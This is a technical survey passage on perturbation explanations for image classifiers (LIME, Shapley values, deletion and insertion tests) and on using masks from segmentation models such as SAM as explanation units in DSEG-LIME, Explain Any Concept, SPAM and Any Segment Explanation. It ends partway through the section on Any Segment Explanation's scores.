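# Segments from learned segmentation models as units in image perturbation explanations

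## How perturbation explanations divide an image into regions

An image classifier returns a probability for each of its classes, such as 0.83 for "Eskimo dog". It computes these probabilities using millions of learned parameters, and inspecting the parameters rarely explains why a probability is high. Perturbation explanations instead hide parts of the image, run the classifier on the altered copies, and score each part by how much hiding it changes the output. This procedure needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier. The classifier being explained is the *target model*, and a region that the method hides or shows as a whole is a *unit*.

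A perturbation explanation requires the image to be divided into regions first. For years, simple algorithms did this by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Since 2023, several research groups have instead used trained segmentation models, which produce regions recognizable as things like dogs, wheels and guitars.

### Why not single pixels

Pixels are the obvious units to mask, but there are too many combinations to test. A typical classifier input of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, and each can be on or off, so there are 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masked copies. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argued against masking pixels independently, partly because a larger space of masks needs more samples for a decent estimate. They also warned of adversarial effects, in which slight changes in pixel values can sharply change a classifier's output. Their method hides soft-edged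 blobs, made by enlarging random 7-by-7 on/off grids to the size of the image. They still ran the classifier on 4,000 to 8,000 masked copies per image.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can take in the explanation, even if each weight is accurate.

### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), is the one that much later work modifies. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the standard software does with an image:

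1. An algorithm divides the image into *d* units that together cover every pixel exactly once. By default these are around 100 *superpixels*, patches of similar colour.
2. LIME draws *n* random on/off vectors, 1,000 by default. Each has one entry per unit, and each entry is 1 (show) or 0 (hide) with equal chance.
3. Every vector becomes an altered copy of the image. Units with a 1 keep their pixels, and units with a 0 receive a *fill*, by default the unit's own mean colour.
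4. The target model classifies all the copies.
5. LIME fits a weighted linear model, the *surrogate*, which predicts the target model's output from the on/off vector.
6. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the scores. Users typically see the five units with the largest positive ones.

Step 5 chooses the coefficients that minimise this loss:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

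Here *y*ᵢ is the target model's output on copy *i*, usually the probability of the class in question, and *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if copy *i* shows unit *j* and 0 if it does not. The coefficient *β*ⱼ is the score of unit *j*, and *β*₀ is a constant. The last term, the sum of the squared coefficients times *λ* (1 by default), discourages large coefficients and matters little when *n* is much larger than *d*. The weight *π*ᵢ makes copies that resemble the original count for more:

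$$\pi_i = \exp\!\left( -\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s_i/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2} \right)$$

where *s*ᵢ is the number of hidden units in copy *i* and *ν* is a width, 0.25 by default. A copy with a tenth of its units hidden gets a weight of about 0.98, one with half hidden about 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden about 0.02. The size and position of the hidden units make no difference to the weight.

The 2016 version by Ribeiro and colleagues differs in that it greys out hidden superpixels and first selects a small number of superpixels with Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Papers that use the name "LIME" therefore do not always use exactly the same method. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, in the limit of many samples and nearly equal weights, a unit's score is the average output over copies that show it minus the average over copies that hide it.

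A classifier cannot accept an image with holes in it, so a hidden unit has to be filled with something, and the fill may leave much of the evidence in place. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and hid every segment but one. The probability fell to 9% when the fill was black, but only to 77% when it was each segment's mean colour, because differences in colour between neighbouring segments preserve edges. A score near zero can therefore mean that the unit is irrelevant, or only that the fill did not remove the evidence in it.

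### Shapley values

LIME's weights are a rule of thumb. The main alternative comes from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let *N* be the set of all *d* units, and let *v*(*S*) be the target model's output when the image shows only the units in *S* and the rest carry the fill. The Shapley value of unit *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[\, v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

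where |*S*| is the number of units in *S*. If one reveals the units one at a time in random order, *φ*ⱼ is the average jump in the output at the moment unit *j* appears.

Suppose an image has two units, a dog and some grass, and the probability of "dog" is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.7 with only the dog visible, 0.2 with only the grass visible, and 0.9 with both visible. The dog adds 0.6 if it is revealed first and 0.7 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 0.65. The grass adds 0.1 or 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference in probability between the full image and the one with both units hidden.

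Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among additive scores only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a feature absent from the input scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME's default weights do not produce Shapley values, but the same regression does with a different weighting and no penalty on the coefficients. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's estimation method, is based on this result. Calculating the values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of units, which means 1,024 copies of the image for ten units and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

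The theorem applies once the units and the fill have been chosen. Dividing the same image differently produces a new set of Shapley values, and the theorem's guarantee holds for those too.

### Local fit, fidelity and the deletion and insertion tests

*Local fit* is how well the surrogate reproduces the target model's outputs on the perturbed copies. Researchers usually report it as R², the share of the variation in those outputs that the surrogate accounts for, where 1 is a perfect score. *Fidelity* is how well the explanation reflects what the target model responds to. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Ribeiro and colleagues called their aim "local fidelity" and proposed to estimate it on the perturbed copies.

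A surrogate can fit the classifier's outputs well without showing which part of the image mattered. If the whole image is a single unit, there are only two possible copies, so a straight line passes through both outputs and R² is 1, but the explanation doesn't locate anything within the image. More realistically, if a classifier responds only to a dog's collar and the unit is the whole dog, the surrogate may fit very well while the score goes to the dog. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a behaviour that no pattern of present and absent superpixels can explain.

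Fidelity, unlike local fit, is not easy to compute because explanations have no ground truth, as *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes. The usual substitutes are two tests that Petsiuk and colleagues defined. The deletion test removes pixels in batches, highest scores first, and records the target model's probability for the class after each batch. A low area under the resulting curve is good, because removing the pixels the model relies on should make the probability drop sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores pixels in the same order, and a high area is good. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, Petsiuk and colleagues reported deletion areas of 0.108 for RISE and 0.122 for LIME, and insertion areas of 0.727 and 0.694, respectively.

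Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas in the insertion test because regions revealed on a plain canvas can create misleading evidence, such as an oval patch that a classifier takes for a balloon. Blurring the canvas reduces this problem. In the deletion test, they set the removed pixels to a constant value instead, because a good classifier can use the surroundings to recover the detail lost when a small region is blurred.

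Deletion and insertion scores both depend on the size of the regions. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested one explanation method with finer and coarser grids on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that sharper maps did better on deletion and coarser maps did better on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from the real one.

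Petsiuk and colleagues rejected testing an explanation's fidelity by how well the highlighted region matches the object a person would outline. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a correct explanation highlights the road and scores lower on this test. The objection is especially strong when the units already have the outlines of objects.

### Superpixels and the complaint against them

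Most superpixels in this literature come from two algorithms, SLIC and Quickshift. SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) places a chosen number of centres on a regular grid. It then assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, measured by a mixture of colour difference and distance in the image, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats these two steps. Quickshift, LIME's default, treats each pixel as a point in a space with three colour and two position dimensions, and links it to a neighbour in a denser part of that space. Pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form one superpixel. SLIC lets the user set the approximate number of regions and how compact they are, while Quickshift offers no direct control over their number or size.

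Neither algorithm identifies objects, so a superpixel boundary may run down the middle of a face, or a single superpixel may join an ear to the wall behind it. Giraud and Clément (2024), in *Superpixel Segmentation*, call the task ill-posed because superpixels should follow the colours in the image but also stay similar in size and shape, requirements that conflict most visibly at thin structures. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, argue that explanations based on superpixels highlight areas that match no recognisable concept, and that images with many segments can yield contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

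Dividing an object among several superpixels also changes its scores, even when the model stays the same. Garreau and Mardaoui calculated this effect for an artificial detector that outputs 1 only when every pixel of a given shape is lit. A superpixel that contains the whole shape gets a LIME score of about 1, but if the shape falls across *p* superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(*p*−1), which is an eighth for four superpixels.

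*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) showed that LIME's explanations of a real classifier, which detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells, depend on the superpixel algorithm. The team ran LIME on 85 correctly classified infected cells and measured how much the top-scoring superpixel overlapped with a region that people had marked as relevant, using the Jaccard coefficient (1 means identical). The overlap was 0.52 for default Quickshift, 0.89 for a tuned version, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed, another superpixel algorithm. Since the classifier did not change, the differences come from how the image was divided. They do not show which algorithm explains the classifier most accurately, because the overlap measures agreement with human judgement and the team had tuned the algorithms to maximise it.

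Sokol and Flach make the general point that the choice of units defines the question an explanation answers. For example, asking how much a patch of brown matters to a classifier is different from asking how much the dog matters to the same classifier.

### What Segment Anything returns

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, made units of the second kind easy to produce. It is a *segmenter*, a trained model that proposes masks for objects and their parts. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) trained it to return a valid mask for any prompt, mainly a point, a box or a rough mask. A point on a shirt may refer to the shirt or to its wearer, so SAM returns three masks for a single point, which often correspond to a whole, a part and a subpart.

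To create SAM's training data, professional annotators first outlined whatever they found most prominent in each image. Meta advised them to choose things they could name or describe but did not collect the names, so the masks have no labels. SAM learned from these masks, helped the annotators make more, and finally generated masks without them. The finished dataset has 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images, all generated automatically. What SAM outlines can therefore be traced back to the annotators' choices.

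Explanation methods mostly need the automatic mode, which requires no user. To build the dataset, Mintun and colleagues prompted SAM with a 32-by-32 grid of points over the image, and with further grids over enlarged crops. They kept masks that the model rated as accurate and that hardly changed when the cut-off between object and background moved slightly. They then discarded near-duplicates and masks covering almost the entire image, which left about 100 masks per image. Unlike LIME's segments, these masks can overlap, as when a wheel's mask lies inside a car's, and they leave some pixels uncovered. They also have no labels identifying what they show.

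SAM 2 (2024) extended the same kind of prompting to video. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a short noun phrase such as "striped cat", or an example image region, and returns a separate mask for every matching instance. It still accepts clicks and boxes, and Meta's *facebook/sam3* model card still lists mask generation as a use. With SAM 3, a unit can have a name from the start, though a person or another model must first supply the phrases. Meta's March 2026 announcement of *SAM 3.1* describes a faster way to track up to 16 objects at once in video. It also repeats that SAM 3 struggles with specialist concepts such as "platelet" without further training, which matters for medical uses.

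### Fidelity and comprehension

Proposals to replace superpixels with SAM's masks soon followed. Explain Any Concept combines the masks with Shapley values, and Knab and colleagues' DSEG-LIME passes them to LIME. Object-shaped units could improve fidelity if they divide the image along lines that the classifier also responds to, but they might instead impose the segmenter's lines on a classifier that relies on texture, background or half an object.

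The other is comprehension, meaning what people can correctly infer about the target model from the explanation, whereas preference is only what they say they like. In an early example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing LIME's explanations and 25 did afterwards, while the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Those explanations used superpixels and were compared with no explanation at all, so the experiment does not show whether a husky-shaped unit would have helped the students or drawn their attention to the animal. Knab and colleagues concede that an explanation users find intuitive may not reflect how the model operates.

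## Turning a segmentation model's masks into units

Before SAM, anyone who wanted object-shaped units usually had to draw them. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a version of LIME in which the user traces a region on the screen or uploads a finished mask. K-means clustering then splits the areas inside and outside the outline separately, so no superpixel crosses it. The software suggests how many superpixels to make on each side to keep them all about the same size, and the user can ask for more inside the outline if the object has fine detail.

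The idea came out of work with medical images. Hryniewska and colleagues found that LIME's superpixels segment images poorly when one object partly covers another, when the image is noisy, or when a strong pattern such as a zebra's stripes breaks up the animal. In an X-ray, neighbouring organs can be almost equally bright, which makes them hard for a colour-based algorithm to separate. If a dataset already records where the lung lesions are, a user can upload those outlines as masks and check whether a classifier trained on other data relies on the lesions at all.

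LIMEcraft also lets the user recolour, move, rotate, resize or delete the outlined region. When the team recoloured the lesion in a photograph of skin, the classifier's top prediction changed from a mole (55%) to a benign keratosis (99.8%). Hiding the lesion could have shown that it mattered, but not that its colour did. The method is laborious because a person has to outline something in every image, and that person decides in advance which object to outline.

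Semantic segmentation networks, which give every pixel one label from a fixed list such as "wall", "bed" or "tree", removed the need to draw regions by hand. *Visualizing the Effect of Semantic Classes* (López-Cifuentes, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2020) and *Characterizing a scene recognition model by identifying the effect of input features* (Escudero-Viñolo, Bescós and colleagues, 2023) used such classes to explain scene recognition models, which label whole images as, for example, "bedroom" or "street". *Context-based Image Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* likewise hid segmented components of a scene, and presented the scores as a bar chart and a short written justification.

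Unlike SAM's masks, labelled classes come with names and cover the image without overlapping, since each pixel gets exactly one label. But the network can only find classes on its label list, and if the unit is a whole class, two people in a photograph disappear together.

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) can segment an image without a fixed list of classes or input from a user. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma et al., 2023) was the first paper to use SAM's masks as the "concepts" of an explanation.

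### Why raw masks do not work as units

LIME needs a partition of the image. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, states this requirement formally. SAM's automatic masks do not form a partition because they overlap and leave gaps.

Overlapping masks make it unclear which pixels to hide when a unit is off. Suppose a wheel's mask lies inside a car's, and LIME draws a copy of the image with the car on and the wheel off. One could hide a pixel if any mask containing it is off, or show it if any mask containing it is on. One could also cut the wheel out of the car's mask so that the two no longer overlap.

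These rules give different scores. Say the probability of "car" is 0.1 with everything hidden, 0.6 with only the bodywork visible, 0.2 with only the wheel visible, and 0.9 with the whole car visible. The Shapley values are then:

| Rule for the shared pixels | Car (or bodywork) | Wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Hide them if either mask is off | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Show them if either mask is on | 0.75 | 0.05 |
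| Cut the wheel out of the car's mask | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The classifier and the image are the same in all three rows, but the wheel's score varies by a factor of four.

Gaps, the pixels that no mask covers, cause a less noticeable error. If the method leaves these pixels visible in every altered copy, whatever they contribute to the prediction goes into the surrogate's constant term, and no unit gets credit for it. *Superpixel Anything* (Walther, Giraud and Clément, 2025) distinguishes gaps that are large and effectively background from thin strips along the edges of objects.

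The masks also range in size from a shirt button to most of a building. LIME's weights don't depend on area, so hiding the button counts as much as hiding the building. The missing names don't affect the calculation, but they leave the reader to decide what a highlighted shape is.

### DSEG-LIME

DSEG-LIME (DSEG stands for "data-driven segmentation") changes how LIME makes its units but keeps its sampling and surrogate the same. Knab and colleagues handle overlapping masks by arranging them in a tree, with each part below the whole it belongs to.

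For a photograph of a parked car, SAM might return masks that include the car (40,000 pixels), a wheel (900 pixels, 880 of them inside the car mask) and the emblem on the bonnet (300 pixels).

DSEG-LIME obtains these masks from SAM's automatic mode, with the usual 32-by-32 grid of points. It then discards every mask smaller than 500 pixels, which removes the emblem but keeps the wheel. Knab and colleagues tried minimum sizes from 100 to 2,000 pixels and chose 500 as a compromise, because higher minimums left fewer segments but larger uncovered areas.

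For each pair of remaining masks, the method calculates

$$\text{Overlap}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|}$$

which is the share of *s*₂ that lies inside *s*₁. With the car as *s*₁ and the wheel as *s*₂, the overlap is 880/900, or 0.98. The other way round it is 880/40,000, or 0.02. The wheel is therefore almost entirely inside the car, while the car is hardly inside the wheel at all. When the overlap exceeds a set threshold, *s*₂ becomes a child of *s*₁, so the wheel becomes the car's child. A hubcap inside the wheel would also be inside the car, which gives two routes from the car down to the hubcap. The algorithm keeps one route between any two masks, chosen by the overlaps along it and its length.

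The user then picks a depth. At depth 1, the units are the masks that are not part of a larger mask, such as the car, the road and a tree. The wheel and the emblem lie inside the car mask, so they are not separate units at this depth and their pixels count as the car's. If the classifier recognised the make of the car by its emblem, the explanation would highlight the whole car.

Finally, the method assigns uncovered pixels to the nearest segment. The 20 pixels of the wheel that lie outside the car mask probably go back to the car, though a few may join the road under the tyre. The result would be worse for a 300-pixel road sign in an unsegmented patch of sky, which would join whichever segment was closest. Knab and colleagues acknowledge this step makes the concepts less distinct, but say it improves the explanations.

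These steps left an average of 21 units per image across the team's 100 ImageNet photographs, compared with around 100 superpixels in LIME's default setup. The team ran the target model on 256 altered copies of each image and highlighted up to three units with scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. With EfficientNetB4, the classifier they mainly studied, one explanation took 28.5 seconds, compared with 16.1 seconds for LIME with SLIC superpixels. Most of the difference is segmentation time.

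### Going down a level

At depth 2, DSEG-LIME takes the *k* highest-scoring units from the first round (the user sets *k*), brings in their children, and runs the scoring again. If the car scored highest in the first round, the second would test its wheels, doors and windows.

Knab and colleagues show this with a photograph that EfficientNetB4 classified as "airliner" with a probability of 0.86. The first round highlighted the aircraft and the second its fuselage. A horse–zebra hybrid, which the classifier labelled "zebra" with a probability of 0.17, is a more informative example. At depth 1 the explanation highlights the entire animal, which does little to explain why the classifier preferred "zebra" to "sorrel", its class for the horse. At depth 2 it highlights only the parts with zebra-like markings.

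The second round can only use parts that SAM found. SAM found none in a photograph of a banana, so the explanations at both depths were identical. DSEG-LIME also splits only high-scoring units, so it can miss an important part of a unit that scored poorly. This could happen if one part of an object raised the probability of the class and another lowered it by a similar amount. The whole object's score would be close to zero, and DSEG-LIME would never test the two parts separately.

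The paper's text and pseudocode also differ on what the second round contains. In the text, the children join the existing depth-1 units. The pseudocode, which Knab and colleagues repeat on their project page, keeps only the children and assigns every other pixel to the nearest one. Under the pseudocode, the sky around the airliner becomes part of a wing or the tail, so a high score for the wing could come from the sky. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix also divides the overlap by the size of the first mask instead of the second, which swaps parent and child. Both points are worth checking when reimplementing the method, because they change the units.

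The tree does not resolve every overlap either. Suppose a pedestrian's mask and the car's mask share a narrow strip, too small for either mask to count as part of the other. Both are units at depth 1, and the software still has to give the strip to one of them.

The effect of the minimum size also depends on image resolution, because the minimum is a fixed number of pixels. In a 224-by-224 image, 500 pixels are 1% of the area, but in a 1,000-by-1,000 photograph they are 0.05%. DSEG-LIME segments the image before the target model receives it, so if the model's input is 224 by 224, a 500-pixel unit from the larger photograph shrinks to about 25 pixels. Knab and colleagues note that DSEG-LIME's measured advantage is less evident for models with small inputs, such as ResNet. A minimum set as a fraction of the image's area would at least treat photographs of different resolutions alike.

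The units also depend on the segmenter and its settings. Knab and colleagues got better results when they relaxed SAM's filter for unstable masks. They also tried replacing SAM with DETR, an older segmentation model. DETR returns no nested masks, so there is no tree and no depth 2, and its segments often matched no recognisable concept.

### Flat sets and leftover units

Explain Any Concept, by Sun and colleagues, uses a simpler scheme that treats the objects SAM returns as a flat set of concepts, with no tree, and calculates a Shapley value for each. A wheel and the car it belongs to can then both receive a score in one pass, and nobody has to choose a tree depth.

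A flat set of masks causes problems if the masks overlap. Sun and colleagues define the output for a set of concepts as the target model's prediction when the method masks all the other concepts. Taken literally, this is the first rule in the table above, under which hiding the car also hides the wheel, even in a copy where the wheel should be present. The wheel can then contribute only when the car is visible, so its score reflects what it adds to the rest of the car. The same definition leaves pixels outside every concept visible in all copies, so their contribution isn't credited to any concept.

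One remedy for gaps is to make the leftover pixels a unit of their own. Any Segment Explanation, a method from Hasić's *Towards Explainable Image Classification* (2025), combines the masks from SAM and SAM 2 and adds a "residual" segment containing everything that neither model segmented. If the classifier relies on an unsegmented stretch of grass, the residual gets a high score, whereas DSEG-LIME might give that score to the segment containing a nearby dog.

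The residual is harder to interpret, however, because it can consist of a patch of sky, some floor and the thin borders around a dozen objects, and its score doesn't show which of them mattered. A high score is still useful as a warning that the segmenter missed something the classifier uses. Finding out which part mattered would require splitting the residual into connected pieces and testing those.

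Hasić pools the masks of two segmenters with the stated aim of capturing a broader range of concepts, since each may find what the other missed. Pooling also makes duplicates likely, because both models will usually outline the same dog with slightly different edges. This would be a serious problem in LIME, where hiding one copy of the dog while showing the other, nearly identical copy would be close to meaningless. Any Segment Explanation avoids this problem by testing each segment alone, first as the only visible part of the image and then as the only hidden part. Duplicates can still take the top places in the ranking, so that the reader sees one object highlighted twice.

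### Superpixels inside SAM's masks

SPAM (SuperPixel Anything Model), by Walther and colleagues, takes an approach similar to LIMEcraft's, with outlines from SAM. Although it was designed for segmentation rather than explanation, its output meets LIME's requirements exactly. It also turns SAM's masks into a partition without using a tree.

SPAM starts from the same 32-by-32 grid of points and drops masks below a minimum area. It then subtracts smaller masks from the larger ones they overlap until no overlaps remain. In the parked car example, the wheel keeps its 900 pixels and the car shrinks to 39,120. DSEG-LIME at depth 1 instead merges the wheel into the car.

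Large leftover areas become additional background objects. The thin strips along borders stay unassigned, and their pixels can later join any nearby superpixel. This seems better than assigning every leftover pixel to the nearest segment, because a large patch of sky becomes its own region and only the narrow strips, where it is hard to tell which object a pixel belongs to, join a neighbour.

Next, SPAM fills each object with superpixels in proportion to its area. If the user asks for *K* superpixels in an image of area |*I*|, object *O*ᵢ receives

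$$K_i = K \, \frac{|O_i|}{|I|}$$

of them, so an object that covers 8% of the image gets 8 out of 100. A neural network supplies features for the clustering, and a pixel inside an object can only join superpixels in the same object. An optional mode puts more superpixels into the objects that a second network marks as salient, and correspondingly fewer into the background.

In LIME, such units would be similar in size and would not cross the edge of any object that SAM had found. They could also reveal that a classifier responds to half a dog, which a whole-dog unit cannot show. But they bring back the effect that Garreau and Mardaoui calculated, in which dividing an object lowers the score of every piece. There are also more units to sample, and the reader again sees patches that are hard to identify. Adding up the scores within each SAM mask would, however, restore an object-level summary.

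### Units with names

None of these methods produces names for its masks. With SAM 3, the user can prompt with a name, such as "yellow school bus". Carion and colleagues trained the model on a dataset with 4 million distinct concept labels, so users can choose from far more words than a semantic segmentation network's fixed list contains. The explanation can then include a score of 0.20 for "wheel", and users can compare the scores for "wheel" across many photographs. This comparison is difficult with unnamed masks, because nothing links the wheel in one image to the wheel in another.

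Segments can also be named after they are made. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses SAM to turn boxes around likely concepts into masks. It then compares each masked segment with a list of concept names using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, which gives each segment a similarity score for every name. A classifier built to be interpretable takes these segments and calculates each one's contribution directly, so none need to be hidden. The same labelling step could attach names to DSEG-LIME's units, but a segment that CLIP misjudged would have the wrong name beside a correct importance score.

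Masks from text prompts still have to be turned into a partition. The masks for "car" and "wheel" overlap, just as SAM's automatic masks do, and the user has to decide how to handle pixels that no mask covers. SAM 3 returns a separate mask for each matching object, so the user also has to choose whether three dogs are one unit or three.

The wording of the prompt also matters. *Toward Robust In-Context Segmentation via Concept Guidance* (2026) describes a search for the phrase that works best with SAM 3 when the user supplies example images instead of words. A language model that can process images proposes candidate phrases, which are ranked by a score based on SAM 3's output. The language model then expands the best candidates into near-synonyms and more specific terms, repeating the process until a phrase scores high enough. Searching among near-synonyms suggests that they can produce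 different masks. An explanation built on "automobile" might therefore have slightly different units and scores from one built on "car", even though the target model never receives either word.

The larger risk is that users won't think to prompt for something the classifier relies on. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, the classifier relied on the snow. A user who prompted SAM 3 for "dog", "person" and "tree" would get no unit for snow, and a method that assigned leftover pixels to the nearest segment would credit much of the snow's effect to the dog. If the leftover pixels formed a residual unit instead, that unit would at least get a high score, though the score wouldn't identify snow as the cause.

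## Scoring the segments: linear surrogates, Shapley values and single removals

Once the image is divided into units, the target model's outputs still have to be turned into one score per unit, and different rules can give very different scores. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, each its own unit, and the model's probability of "dog" is 0.9 if at least one dog is visible and 0 if neither is. Hiding one dog leaves the probability at 0.9 because the other is still visible, so a rule based on single removals gives each dog 0. Showing one dog on an otherwise hidden image raises the probability from 0 to 0.9, so a rule based on single insertions gives each dog 0.9. The Shapley value averages a dog's contribution over both orders in which the dogs can be added. A dog contributes 0.9 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so each gets 0.45.

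All three numbers are correct for this classifier. The 0 means that this dog is not necessary for the classification, the 0.9 means that it is sufficient on its own, and the 0.45 is its share of the total. Such cases are common with learned segments, because a segmenter usually returns each animal, wheel or window as a separate segment.

### The LIME regression with about 20 units

DSEG-LIME keeps LIME's regression, and Knab and colleagues note that the surrogate uses only the segments from SAM. With an average of 21 segments, the surrogate has only 22 coefficients, including the constant, so 256 altered copies provide about 12 copies per coefficient. Standard LIME, with 1,000 copies and around 100 superpixels, has about 10. DSEG-LIME therefore gets a similar ratio with about a quarter of the classifier runs.

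Having fewer units also makes the hidden share vary more from copy to copy. LIME hides each unit with probability one half, so with 100 units nearly every copy has between 40% and 60% of them hidden. With 21 units, the range is about 29% to 71%. Over these ranges, LIME's default weights fall from 0.67 to 0.34 with 100 units and from 0.83 to 0.18 with 21. Copies that resemble the original photograph therefore have more influence on the fit when there are fewer units.

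Knab and colleagues also scored the same segments with three modified versions of LIME that sample the copies or fit the surrogate differently. Most results varied little between versions, which they attributed to the small number of segments. When they explained each image 16 times, the coefficients had an average standard deviation of 0.010 with all four versions.

If all copies count about equally, LIME gives each of the two dogs 0.45, the same as the Shapley value. The average output is 0.9 over copies that show a given dog and 0.45 over copies that hide it, since the other dog is visible in half of those. But the surrogate behind these scores fits badly, because it adds a separate contribution for each dog, while the model's output is the same with one dog visible as with both. The surrogate predicts 0.225 with no dog visible, 0.675 with one and 1.125 with both, although a probability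 cannot exceed 1.

LIME's default weights also cause a problem when there are very few units. If the two dogs are the only units, the copy with both hidden has a weight of about 0.0003. The regression then relies almost entirely on the other three kinds of copy, which all have an output of 0.9, and gives both dogs a score close to zero. With 18 more units that have no effect on the output, the weights distort the scores much less, and each dog scores roughly 0.4. A photograph in which the segmenter finds only two or three objects may therefore need a wider weighting or a different scoring rule.

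### Explain Any Concept's sampled Shapley values

Explain Any Concept estimates Shapley values by sampling. For each concept *i*, Sun and colleagues draw *K* random subsets of the other concepts and average how much adding *i* changes the output:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\, v(S_k \cup \{i\}) - v(S_k) \,\big]$$

This average approaches the Shapley value only if every subset size from zero to *d* − 1 is equally likely. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 samples. When the target model was ResNet-50, running it on all the masked copies of a single image took more than 24 hours.

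They therefore train a small surrogate for each image and sample from that instead. The design takes advantage of how ResNet-50 is built. Almost all of the network serves to convert the image into 2,048 numbers, its features, and one last layer converts the features into a score for each class. The surrogate keeps the last layer and replaces everything before it:

$$f'(b) = f_{\text{fc}}\big(h(b)\big), \qquad h: \{0,1\}^d \to \mathbb{R}^m$$

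Here *b* is the on/off vector of the *d* concepts, *m* is the number of features, *f*_fc is the target model's own final layer, and *h* is the part that needs training. *Improving the Explain-Any-Concept* (2024), a follow-up paper, describes *h* as a single linear layer. In effect, each concept has a fixed list of 2,048 numbers, and the surrogate adds up the lists of the visible concepts.

For each image, the procedure is as follows:

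1. SAM segments the image into concepts.
2. The method draws random on/off vectors, masks the image accordingly, and records the target model's probabilities for all classes.
3. It trains *h* to reproduce these probabilities, using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The final layer stays frozen.
4. It estimates the Shapley values by sampling from the surrogate, without running the target model again.
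5. It shows the user the subset of concepts whose values have the largest sum and masks the rest. Taken literally, this subset contains every concept with a positive value.

Sun and colleagues argue that LIME's linear surrogate is too simple to approximate a deep network, and that keeping the target model's final layer preserves part of its calculation. Their surrogate has an advantage in the two-dogs example because its output passes through the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. The probability can therefore level off at 0.9 when the second dog appears.

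Both *h* and the final layer are linear, so each class score before the softmax is a sum of one contribution per concept. The surrogate therefore can't represent a class score that rises only when two particular concepts appear together, such as a rider and a horse. *Improving the Explain-Any-Concept* removes this restriction by adding a nonlinear step to the trainable part.

In the team's ImageNet experiments, an explanation took about 245 seconds with this surrogate. An ordinary linear surrogate took 36 seconds and did only slightly worse on the deletion and insertion tests. A version that did not reuse the target model's final layer took 288 seconds and did far worse, so the benefit seems to come from reusing that layer and not from the surrogate's larger size.

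The number of samples also looks high for small sets of concepts. If the 50,000 samples apply to each concept, as the formula suggests, an image with 21 concepts requires 2.1 million surrogate outputs (50,000 × 21 × 2). A set of 21 concepts has about that many subsets, so the same amount of work would give the surrogate's exact Shapley values. Sampling becomes necessary with larger sets, such as the 100 or so masks that SAM's automatic mode can return.

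Whether computed exactly or approximated, these are Shapley values of the surrogate. Each one is an average of differences between two outputs, so if the surrogate's output is within 0.05 of the target model's for every subset, each value is within 0.1 of the target model's Shapley value. An error of 0.1 could easily change the order of two concepts with similar scores.

Reusing the final layer also requires access to the target model's weights, so Explain Any Concept in its standard form, unlike LIME, cannot explain a classifier behind a web service. Knab and colleagues object that it cannot explain arbitrary models. Sun and colleagues describe their pipeline as independent of the target model, and they applied it to other architectures, including a vision transformer. Both can be true because the method can handle many kinds of network, as long as the user has the weights and can separate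 off the last layer. With the linear surrogate, the method needs only the model's outputs.

### Any Segment Explanation's two tests

Any Segment Explanation dispenses with both the surrogate and the sampling. Hasić scores each segment with two tests on the target model itself, and Hasić and Krivić (2025), in *Understanding Image Classification Prediction with Any Segment Explanation*, published the method as a conference paper. Let *x* be the image, *b* a blank image, *c*ᵢ the mask of segment *i* (1 inside the segment and 0 elsewhere) and *ŷ* the predicted class. The insertion score is the effect of adding the segment to the blank image:

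$$IS_i = f(b + x \odot c_i)[\hat{y}] - f(b)[\hat{y}]$$

The deletion score is the effect of removing the segment from the full image:

$$DS_i = f(x)[\hat{y}] - f(x - x \odot c_i)[\hat{y}]$$

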